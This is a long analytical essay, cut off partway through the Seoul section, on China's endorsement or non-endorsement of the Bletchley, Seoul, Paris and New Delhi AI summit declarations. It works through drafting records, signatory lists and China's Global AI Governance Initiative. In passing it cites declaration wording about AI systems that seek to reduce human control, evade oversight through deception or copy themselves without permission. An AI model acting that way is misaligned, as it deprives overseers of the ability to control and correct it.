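# What drives China's endorsement or refusal of AI summit declarations

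## The summits, their declarations and China's declared policy

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, technology companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of AI. Britain held the first in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted since. Each summit has produced a declaration, a non-binding text that the host issues with a list of the states that endorse it. China endorsed the Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi declarations. At Seoul, it attended the ministers' session but was not on the list. Beijing rarely explains these choices, so most accounts of its motives are inferred from the wording, the timing and the behaviour of other governments.

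The series began with a narrow purpose. Time describes it as a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI, and the British meeting, the "AI Safety Summit", dealt mainly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Participants planned a follow-up every six months, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, but the intervals soon grew longer and the agenda wider. South Korea added innovation and inclusivity, France made trust in AI one of five topics at its "AI Action Summit", and India organised its "AI Impact Summit" largely around access and economic development. The declarations concern civilian AI, while military uses have a separate series, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain).

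| Summit | Date | Host | China's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Endorsed |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Attended the ministers' session, did not endorse |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Endorsed; the United States declined |
| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India | Endorsed, as did the United States |

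The official texts from the first two summits show whether China endorsed them. China is on the list at the end of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), but it is not among the countries named at the start of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that China signed the declaration in Paris, and Fortune (2026) reported that it endorsed the one in New Delhi. The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

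### How a declaration is made

Before the summit, the host circulates a draft, governments comment, the host revises it, and each government decides whether to endorse it. Britain did this quickly. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that attendees had received a draft dated 16 October 2023 and that the final wording was due by 25 October, a week before the meeting.

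The wording became milder between the draft and the published declaration. The draft had a passage on AI systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The published declaration refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and the models' "most dangerous capabilities" have become their "most significant" ones. The two versions don't show who wanted the milder language, and China is only one candidate among the 28 countries on the list.

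The European Union leaves a much fuller record of its negotiations, because the European Commission negotiates for the Union and the member governments have to approve the result. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the dates for Paris. The Commission announced on 19 November 2024 that it intended to endorse a statement, and on 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. National delegations discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and sent written feedback, and the Commission submitted a revised final version on 4 February. The copy of 7 February, the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still had "XX" in place of the number of participating countries. Beijing publishes no comparable record, so China's own requests,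 if it made any, are largely a matter of guesswork.

The New Delhi summit followed much the same course. The EU opened its procedure in mid-January 2026 with a note on the Commission's intention to begin discussions. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, ended with a placeholder list of endorsing countries, named A, B and C. By 13 February, three days before the summit opened, the EU had a text ready for endorsement in a Council note, which Table.Media published.

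By the time delegations meet, the text is close to final, but the list of signatories is still open. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, delayed the declaration by a day to add more names. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he said, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80. The declaration appeared with 88 countries and organisations, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late, so a state that hasn't signed by the closing day can sometimes still join.

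This complicates any explanation based on wording. A host that wants many signatories has a reason to soften the text until reluctant governments can accept it, so a bland declaration may be partly a result of China's participation (or Washington's) as well as a reason for it. There is some evidence that this happened at New Delhi. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became a "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. If that is right, the change came early, since the draft of 10 February already has the new name.

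### Attending, endorsing and refusing

A government can attend a summit without endorsing its declaration, or endorse the declaration while barely taking part. China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year and one participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". The Bletchley declaration doesn't distinguish attendance from endorsement, because it closes with a single list of the "countries represented".

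The Seoul summit produced two lists of signatories. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration, on 21 May, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement a day later, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China signed neither, but the hosts had invited it only to the ministers' meeting, as CSIS notes, so only its absence from the ministers' list might indicate its view of the text.

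Non-endorsement means that a state is absent from the list for any reason, whether it rejected the text, kept silent or was never invited to join. Refusal means that a state could have joined and didn't, though even that doesn't establish a motive. The programme that the UK government (2024) published for the Seoul ministers' session mentions 30 countries, three more than endorsed the ministers' statement. Brazil, China and Ireland are the countries on the Bletchley list that are missing from the statement. Ireland belongs to the EU, which did endorse, so its absence is weak evidence of an objection. China's absence from the list isn't enough on its own to show that it was protesting.

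Some governments refuse openly. At Paris, the British prime minister's office said it had not been able to agree to every part of the text, according to British media reports cited by The Wire. A declaration differs from a chair's summary, which the host issues on its own authority. Britain also published the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), and China's attendance alone does not make anything in that summary China's position.

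None of the declarations is legally binding, and a government can endorse one while conceding very little. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (eNCA, 2026), and a day later the United States was listed among the declaration's endorsers.

Governments nevertheless handle these texts with some care. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all EU member states voted on the Paris statement and that Italy entered a reservation over the lack of detail about one initiative in it, a platform for public-interest AI. One reason for care is that other people quote the texts later. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, lists the Bletchley Declaration among its evidence that China wants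 to coordinate on AI. Declarations also refer to earlier summits. The Paris statement commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, so China endorsed praise for the Seoul summit although it had not joined the statement issued there.

The declarations also bring governments prestige. In a speech, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, presented the Bletchley text as the first international statement of its kind (UK government, 2023). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun similarly said that signing the Paris declaration demonstrated China's commitment to promoting global AI development and governance, according to *China pursues AI to benefit all*, an article in the state-run China Daily (Cao, 2025).

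### The Global AI Governance Initiative

China had set out its own position before it endorsed any of these texts. President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of overseas infrastructure and investment. Five days later China's ambassador to the United Nations sent it to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). Because the Initiative predates the summits, Beijing could not have written it afterwards to justify its answers there. The British draft was circulating at the time, but the timing alone doesn't show that the Initiative was a reply to Britain.

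The full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has five themes that bear on summit declarations:

- Equal participation. All countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI.
- Sovereignty. Suppliers of AI products should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and nobody should use AI to interfere in another state's internal affairs or social system.
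- The United Nations. China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI.
- Developing countries. They should have more representation and voice, and help to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it.
- Exclusive groups. China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development, and also technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain.

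The last item names no country. American export controls on advanced chips are the obvious candidate, though that is a reading of the text.

The Initiative also addresses safety, calling for testing and assessment based on levels of risk, management by tier and category, and AI that always remains under human control. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) lists risk-based testing among the core components. So China cannot object in principle to sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are. If it objects to a summit text that does this, the more likely reason is who sets the risk categories, how specific they are, or where the work happens. The Initiative also asks for a gradual approach, decisions by consensus and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries", and China could cite any of these to support a refusal.

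That breadth makes the Initiative a weak explanation of China's behaviour. Nearly any declaration contains something that matches it, and a reader who already knows whether China endorsed the declaration can usually find a clause that fits the decision. The Initiative is a better guide to what Beijing will praise in public. Its main themes have lasted. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, found American and Chinese policy statements still at odds over the role of bodies like the UN, and Xi called again in July 2026 for a global framework based on consensus. But while supporting the UN, China has also been building a body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it that month, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China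 divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

Several Chinese state bodies take part in international AI governance. The science ministry spoke for China at Bletchley through its vice-minister Wu Zhaohui, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). Vice-premier Zhang Guoqing spoke at Paris as Xi's special representative, and the foreign ministry explained the signature afterwards. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also published the Initiative, and one of its directors proposed using it as a guide for technical standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. Five ministries and agencies, including the foreign and science ministries, organised the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai with the city government. These roles don't show who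 makes the final decision on a summit declaration. But the change from a vice-minister at Bletchley to a vice-premier at Paris suggests that Beijing gave the later summit more political weight or wanted to show France more courtesy.

### Five explanations to test

Each explanation below comes with the kind of observation that would count against it.

1. China endorses texts whose wording is general enough to ask nothing specific of it. A refusal of an equally vague text would count against this, and so would the endorsement of a demanding one.
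2. China endorses texts with UN-centred language (the UN, its resolutions or its bodies as a basis or venue for AI governance) and development language (access to AI, capacity-building, the needs of poorer countries). It would count against this if China refused a text rich in both, or endorsed one with little of either.
3. China stays away from threshold-style commitments, meaning promises to define the level of capability or risk at which a model counts as severely dangerous without safeguards. One endorsement of a text containing such a promise would do serious damage here.
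4. China uses its answer as a signal toward Washington, for instance by joining where the United States has walked away. If China gives the same answer whether the United States joins or declines, the explanation loses most of its force.
5. China's answer follows its relations with the host. Endorsing a text from a host with which it is on poor terms would count against this, as would refusing one from a friendly host.

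More than one of these explanations can be true, and the first and third are hard to separate because a threshold promise makes a text less general. The bigger difficulty is the small number of cases. China endorsed the declarations at three of the four summits, but not at Seoul, so anything unique to Seoul will appear to explain China's behaviour, even if it had no influence. China's responses to AI texts outside the series provide some more cases, although the forums and stakes differ.

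## Bletchley Park 2023: China endorses a general statement on risk

Britain announced on 19 September 2023 that it had invited China to the AI Safety Summit. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading nations in the technology, according to VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*. The timing was awkward because news had just broken of a parliamentary researcher's arrest under the Official Secrets Act (Guernsey Press, 2023). Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's own party, wrote to ask him to reconsider, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Paul Scully (2023), a technology minister, gave the government's case in a written answer to Parliament, *China: National Security*, saying that inviting China was in the national interest because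 the risks of frontier AI, such as help with biological or cyber-attacks, cross borders. Having defended the invitation at home, the government had good reason to want China to endorse whatever the summit produced.

Britain did not confirm China's acceptance until 26 October. Even then the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said he would wait to see who turned up, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023). The deadline for the declaration's final wording had passed the day before. If Beijing had received the draft along with the other governments, it knew roughly what Britain wanted it to endorse before Britain confirmed that China was coming.

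Vice-Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui led China's delegation. It included people from the foreign ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, Reuters reported. Wu spoke at the opening plenary on 1 November and shared the stage with the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Chinese news report *首个全球性AI声明* ("The first global AI statement"), from Huanqiu, included this scene, presented the declaration prominently and put China first among its signatories.

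Most of what Wu and the delegation said came from the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* gives the fullest account. The delegation asked for more representation for developing countries, equal weight for development and security, and cooperation based on "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit". It also wanted an international mechanism open to every country and a governance framework with broad consensus.

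News organisations emphasised different parts of this. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) led with China's readiness to work with Western governments on managing risk, while the state broadcaster CGTN (2023) described China as taking part "as a developing country". Xinhua's account doesn't mention the declaration.

### What the declaration asked of states

The strongest language in the declaration published by the UK government concerns frontier AI. The signatories accepted that its most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because a system does not do what people intend. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed that these capabilities are hard to predict because nobody fully understands them. It was new for China to sign such a statement alongside the United States,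 but the declaration says much more about the danger than about what governments should do.

States "resolve" to cooperate, support an international network of research on frontier safety and continue a global dialogue. Their agenda is to identify shared risks and build "respective risk-based policies". The policy part mentions evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing and more expertise inside government, but doesn't specify which tests to use, who would run them or what should follow if a model failed. The declaration places the most responsibility on developers of powerful systems and encourages them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

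The declaration sets no fixed threshold for frontier models. It defines them as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed" the most advanced models of the day, so the category changes as the technology advances, and reaching it triggers no action. The declaration also sets no deadline. The only future date it mentions is 2024, for the next meeting, to which the signatories "look forward".

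The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: day 1 and 2 programme* (2023) lists a first-day roundtable that was to cover how developers should define thresholds. The chair's summary, also from the UK government, records a suggestion that models past certain capability thresholds should have to be proven safe before release, and places it among the "more ambitious policies" left for later meetings. China's endorsement covers none of that. But China joined a summit with thresholds on its published agenda, so any dislike Beijing may have of such commitments did not keep it from attending a meeting where others discussed them.

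The declaration refers to human rights three times. It praises efforts to protect "human rights and fundamental freedoms", expresses hope that AI will help people enjoy their rights, and lists the protection of rights among the issues that need attention, alongside transparency, fairness and privacy. China endorsed these passages. They name no treaty and set up no review, and the word "democracy" does not appear, so they gave other governments little basis for holding Beijing to account. Anyone who attributes a later refusal to human rights wording must still explain why China accepted similar wording here.

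The declaration came fairly close to what Wu asked for on development. It refers to bridging the digital divide and welcomes policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and "address the development gap". It also links AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which set 2030 targets in areas such as poverty, health and education. This is its only mention of the UN. The venues it names are "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", which covers the UN, the G7 and the summits themselves. China's own Initiative had just called for discussions within the UN framework, but China signed without getting this. Bletchley therefore gives some support to the idea that development language matters to Beijing, and is evidence against the idea that it insists on UN-centred language.

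The most useful passages for China were probably those on national differences. Governments may classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and a later passage allows, in nearly the same words, for their approaches to differ. This is close to the respect for different policies and practices that the Initiative demands. It also let China endorse the text without changing its own rules. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, told MPs on 8 November that those rules were much more stringent than anything in the West, partly because of political control of speech (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

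Clifford also gave the best available evidence on why the text was so general. After mentioning British and American differences with China, he told the committee that "we obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level". *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a Lowy Institute article, dismissed the outcome as a collection of platitudes.

There were reasons for caution besides China. When the committee asked where agreement had been hardest, Clifford declined to discuss individual countries but named three subjects: whether developers should release powerful models openly, how broadly to define safety, and what happens to countries that use AI but don't make it. Several governments had reasons to want loose wording on at least one of these. Clifford said even the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious at the start.

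### The second day

On 2 November the summit split into two meetings. Sunak chaired one for a small group of governments and companies, and Donelan chaired the other for ministers from all the countries attending.

Sunak's meeting produced the agreement on testing. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and Britain. It also lists ten companies and laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It does not list China or any Chinese company.

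The participants agreed that governments should ensure that frontier models developed in their countries undergo outside evaluation, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. Governments would invest in their own testing capacity, share results where they safely could, and work towards common methods and eventually common standards. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and wanted it ready in time for the next generation.

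The statement was more practical than the declaration, but still soft. Governments "plan" to do most of these things, "depending on their circumstances", and the statement sets no capability threshold. Clifford told the committee that the companies could in theory walk away the next day.

Early reports left China's role unclear. On the day, Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported for Reuters that the second day's talks did not include Chinese representatives. A day later China's science ministry said that Wu had been present, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023), though he had not appeared in the official handshakes or the group photograph. The ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British organisers and declined to say why China, in Reuters' words, "did not agree" to the testing proposal. That phrase suggests that Britain had made China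 an offer and China had turned it down.

The rest of the evidence suggests the opposite. Clifford said the session on testing was always going to be for "like-minded" countries only, and that there had been no disagreement with China about it. Wu had attended the ministers' meeting instead. Clifford gave the committee two reasons for the separation. First, Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it, so the two sides had no common companies to test. Second, the tests were so intrusive that Britain wanted to arrange them only with countries it already worked with on security. One MP pointed out that the first of these could change.

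Several things said or published before the summit ended fit Clifford's account, which he gave afterwards and with an interest in making the summit look harmonious. The programme of 16 October had the prime minister convening a small group while Donelan met her counterparts, but it did not list the group's members. On 1 November Dowden told Bloomberg TV that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. The same day The National (2023) listed the governments and bodies expected at Sunak's first session, including the UN but not China. When a reporter asked Sunak why he had not invited China to discuss testing, he did not dispute the premise. He answered that it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit, Sandle and colleagues reported.

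Britain therefore very likely never offered China a place in the testing agreement. China's absence from that list is non-endorsement rather than refusal, and does not show whether Beijing would have accepted joint testing. Clifford thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime, but hoped the standards might converge.

China did accept something specific in the other meeting. The countries represented at Bletchley agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, to be led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to the chair's statement on the report (UK government, 2023). Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that each country had committed to nominating experts, and Clifford confirmed that China had signed up. The commitment was small, since the report was to summarise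 existing research and make no recommendations. It was still more concrete than anything in the declaration, because nominating an expert is a definite action.

The practical work on testing began among American allies and partners, in the kind of closed group that China's Initiative opposes. Later summaries treated the two meetings as one. In *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, Scully (2023) told Parliament that "an unprecedented range of attendees" had agreed several measures and listed the testing agreement first, so a reader could easily conclude that China was part of it. If a later summit text built on this testing work, endorsing it would mean endorsing a project that had started without China.

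### Why China signed

In their statements from the summit, Chinese officials explained why China attended but didn't say why it signed the declaration. The delegation called the meeting an important platform for dialogue, according to Xinhua, and used it to promote the Initiative. The declaration's passages on development and national differences fit what Wu asked for. It is reasonable to infer that they made the text easier for China to accept, but neither Xinhua nor CGTN quoted a Chinese official saying so.

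Chinese commentators explained the endorsement as a matter of status. An opinion article in China Daily (2023), published four days after the summit, argued that nobody with a basic knowledge of AI could reasonably exclude China from a global summit on it. On this view, the signature confirmed China's place among the leading AI powers. The article represents the view of a state newspaper, not of the ministry that sent Wu.

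In late October, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two prominent researchers at Tsinghua University, joined Western colleagues in warning that advanced AI could threaten human survival. They called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and audits of advanced systems, and a requirement that developers spend 30% of their research budgets on safety. According to Huanqiu, the Financial Times saw these proposals as an early indication of the position China might adopt. The warning shows that prominent scientists in Beijing feared a catastrophe, which may have made the part of the declaration on catastrophic risk easier for China to sign. But the declaration contains none of their proposals, and the scientists were not speaking for the government.

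MIRI argues that China wants to coordinate on AI, and supports this with two of the least demanding passages in the declaration, that AI should be safe and human-centric and that international risks call for international cooperation. Almost any government could agree to those, whatever it thought about testing or limits. Other interpretations focus on China's relations with the United States, since China signed after new American chip controls in October and before Xi's meeting with President Biden in mid-November.

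The second day gives the status explanation some support. Britain would not say whether China had taken part, and the Chinese ministry confirmed Wu's presence itself. But the ministry did not complain publicly about the photograph or the closed session, as a government mainly seeking recognition might have done.

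## Seoul 2024: China attends but does not endorse

The ten countries that had agreed on model testing at Bletchley met again by video, with the EU, on 21 May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Sunak chaired the session together. South Korea had invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia, much as Britain had done in November, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. A larger group of governments, including China's, sent representatives to a second meeting in Seoul the next day.

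The two meetings produced three government texts, and China could realistically have endorsed only the last.

| Text | Date | Endorsed by | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Ten countries and the EU | Not invited to the session |
| Seoul Statement of Intent on AI safety science (annex to the Declaration) | 21 May | The same ten countries and the EU | Not invited to the session |
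| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | 27 countries and the EU | Attended, did not endorse |

### The leaders' texts

The Seoul Declaration would have been awkward for China to endorse. The copy on the Australian government's website calls for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", which the Bletchley Declaration doesn't mention. It also supports a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7's Hiroshima Process. But the declaration has much more UN-centred language than either the Bletchley Declaration or the Ministerial Statement. The leaders put the UN first among the bodies they wanted to work with, welcomed a General Assembly resolution on AI and looked forward to a report from the Secretary-General's AI advisory body. China's absence from the signatories isn't evidence of its view of any of this wording, because nobody had asked it to sign.

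The annex is about AI safety institutes like the one Britain had launched at Bletchley. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) says the leaders may share information about what models can do, monitor safety incidents and build evaluations together. The leaders want a network "among key partners", and they cite the Bletchley testing statement as a starting point. The closed group of November 2023 was therefore becoming more permanent, still without China.

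### What the Ministerial Statement asked of governments

The ministers' agenda was broader than Bletchley's. Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of South Korea's national security office, said the summit would add innovation and inclusivity to safety so that participants could discuss AI's benefits as well as its risks (The Korea Times, 2024). The Chinese delegation had asked at Bletchley for development and security to have equal weight, so the change brought the agenda closer to its position. The Ministerial Statement of the AI Seoul Summit has a section on each of the three themes. Most of what was new for governments is in the safety section and the closing paragraphs.

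Paragraph 1.2 introduces thresholds at which the risks of frontier models would be severe without appropriate safeguards, and ministers acknowledge a role in identifying them. Ministers also recognise that governments should establish frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models in their own jurisdictions and promote outside evaluation of models developed there that could pose severe risks. The frameworks cover "commercially or publicly available" models, which seems to leave out models that a government or company builds only for its own use.

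Near the end, paragraph W3 sets out a plan for this role. Governments intend to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They aim to develop proposals for consideration before the next summit, held in France about nine months later. The statement doesn't set a threshold or specify what should happen when a model reaches one. But unlike the Bletchley Declaration, it gives governments a defined task and a target date.

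The hosts described the work on risk thresholds more firmly than the statement does. In a press release issued on the closing day, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government said that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds". The statement itself never calls the thresholds shared. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, went further, writing of an internationally recognised threshold. If China had signed, headline writers would probably have said that Beijing had accepted common limits on frontier AI, regardless of the verbs in paragraph W3.

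Paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 give examples of severe risk and are more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. The first example is a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The ministers affirm the importance of acting consistently with the two treaties that ban such weapons, with international human rights law, and with Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. China is a party to both treaties and voted for the resolution. The second example is a model that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission. China's own Global AI Governance Initiative says that AI must always remain under human control, so Beijing is unlikely to have objected to the concern itself.

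In paragraph 1.6, ministers affirm the safety institutes' "unique role" in international cooperation. They plan to share best practices and evaluation datasets and to collaborate on safety testing guidelines. They can do this through their institutes "or other relevant institutions", so a country without an institute could still take part. Ministers also recognise that testing methods should reflect cultural and linguistic diversity.

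The development language is at least as strong as in the Bletchley Declaration. In paragraph 3.2, ministers commit to capacity-building and see a need for more joint research and training with developing countries to improve their ability to design and use AI. Paragraph 3.3 encourages developing countries to take part in joint efforts and discussions on the Sustainable Development Goals. That China did not endorse this text suggests that development language is not enough to win its endorsement. The statement names no UN body as a venue for governing AI, but neither did the Bletchley Declaration.

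The Seoul Ministerial Statement made less allowance for national differences than the Bletchley Declaration. It acknowledges "different domestic capacities", which concerns what a country can do more than what it chooses to do, and mentions applicable domestic frameworks only in passing. This made it a worse text for China, whose Initiative calls for "full respect" for differences in national policy.

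Of the 27 countries that endorsed the statement, 17 had no part in the leaders' texts, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. Their endorsement makes it difficult to argue that the statement was unacceptable to developing countries in general, or that only close American allies could sign it. It is weaker evidence of how much the text would have burdened China. The duties in paragraph 1.2 apply to frontier models developed in a country's own jurisdiction, so Kenya could accept them without any effect on a domestic company. China had several companies that they might affect, but so did the United States, which signed.

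### Who attended and who signed

Accounts differ on China's part in the summit. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* says that no Chinese official attended or signed the Seoul Declaration. It adds that Chinese representatives and companies were invited to the ministers' session and a parallel forum, "where they signed ministerial and business statements". Taken literally, this means China endorsed the Ministerial Statement.

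China did not sign the statement. It is missing from the countries named in the statement's first paragraph and from the list of signatories in the British press release. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) is especially useful because it lists participants and adopters separately, and China appears only among the participants. Landi reported the same day that China had taken part in the talks but not signed, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) said that China was present but "not part of the agreements". The Canadian account is therefore very probably a mistake. It may come from a separate pledge on AI safety that one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the day before.

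Its other claim, that no Chinese official attended, is true only of the leaders' session. The British press release says China took part in person on 22 May, with representatives from government, civil society, academia and companies.

Press reports add to the confusion. The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors* reported that 28 countries had adopted the statement, although 21 delegations attended. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* (2024) more accurately described the 28 as "countries and international organizations", since they were 27 countries and the EU. The 21 delegations match the Japanese ministry's list of 19 governments, the European Commission and the United Nations. The Bletchley list also has 28 countries, so a reader could easily assume that the same governments had signed again.

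The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 governments as participants (the Japanese list plus Italy). All of them except China endorsed the Ministerial Statement. Brazil and Ireland, the other Bletchley countries missing from the statement, are not listed as participants. Eight countries endorsed it but are not listed as participants: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria.

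China very likely refused to endorse the Ministerial Statement. Unlike the testing agreement at Bletchley, the statement was not limited to "like-minded" countries. Its endorsers include Saudi Arabia, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates, and the hosts accepted signatures from governments that may not have sent anyone to Seoul. They had invited China to the session, so they probably would not have turned it away as a signatory. This is a strong inference, but no published document shows the hosts offering China the text or China declining it.

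### No official explanation

None of the three governments most directly involved seems to have publicly explained why China didn't endorse the statement, though a remark about it may yet be found in the Chinese or Korean press.

British officials had the best opportunity to address China's missing signature, but their press release doesn't mention it. The release says that China "engaged" in the discussions on safety and that Britain looked forward to continued engagement. The next day Chris Bryant, an opposition spokesman, quoted the release in the House of Commons and asked the technology minister Saqib Bhatti whether China had signed. The UK Parliament's record of the debate, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), shows that Bhatti replied at length on other subjects and never answered. When another member asked how to keep China "in the tent", Bhatti said it was really important for China to be in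 the room. Defending China's invitation to Bletchley had hurt the British government somewhat politically, so it had little reason to draw attention to the result in Seoul, and that may be the only reason Bhatti didn't answer.

South Korean officials were equally discreet. Lee Jong-ho, the science minister who chaired the session with Donelan, told Reuters on the closing day that cooperation on AI was "a necessity". He said nothing about China in the interview as published in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Summit Host South Korea Says World Must Cooperate on AI Technology* (2024). The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reported that the president's office was optimistic, saying continued engagement could lead Chinese leaders to attend a future summit.

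Chinese state media covered the summit but left out the refusal. Yang (2024), in *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration* for China Daily, described the leaders' texts without criticism. The article appeared on the afternoon of 22 May, perhaps too early to include the Ministerial Statement. The same reporter's article of 23 May, *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*, appeared late enough to include it. That article mentions the ministers' session, names Zhipu AI as a signatory of the company pledge and notes that fewer countries took part than in Britain, but doesn't mention the Ministerial Statement or China's position on it. After Bletchley, by contrast, Huanqiu had put China first among the signatories. If Beijing had meant its refusal in Seoul as a public protest, state media would probably have explained what it was protesting about.

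*China holds back at Seoul AI summit* (2024), a note from Trivium China, a firm that follows Chinese policy, compared China's conduct to coming to a party and refusing to have fun. The comparison is fair and treats the outcome as China's choice.

### Possible reasons

Without an official reason, every explanation depends on the text, the guest list and what else was happening at the time.

The promise on thresholds is the most obvious possible reason China did not endorse the text. It is the clearest difference from the one China had endorsed six months earlier, and it would have committed Beijing to a process with a target date. China was also one of the few participants with companies near the frontier, so a future threshold could affect it directly. But the promise was weak, because ministers only planned to identify thresholds, and a government that disliked the proposals could have rejected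 them later.

Some Chinese experts wanted more than this. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, spoke at the ministers' session. He called for international "red lines", continuous testing in all the main centres of AI development, and agreed responses when a model crosses a risk threshold. These responses could include mandatory safety research and human oversight until the developer had proved the system safe. Tse also cited a recent meeting in Beijing where leading scientists had agreed on five red lines, which covered deception and autonomous replication, two of the dangers in paragraph 1.4. He wasn't speaking for the government, but his remarks show that a Chinese organisation could argue for thresholds in front of Chinese officials, which would be surprising if Beijing regarded the whole idea as hostile.

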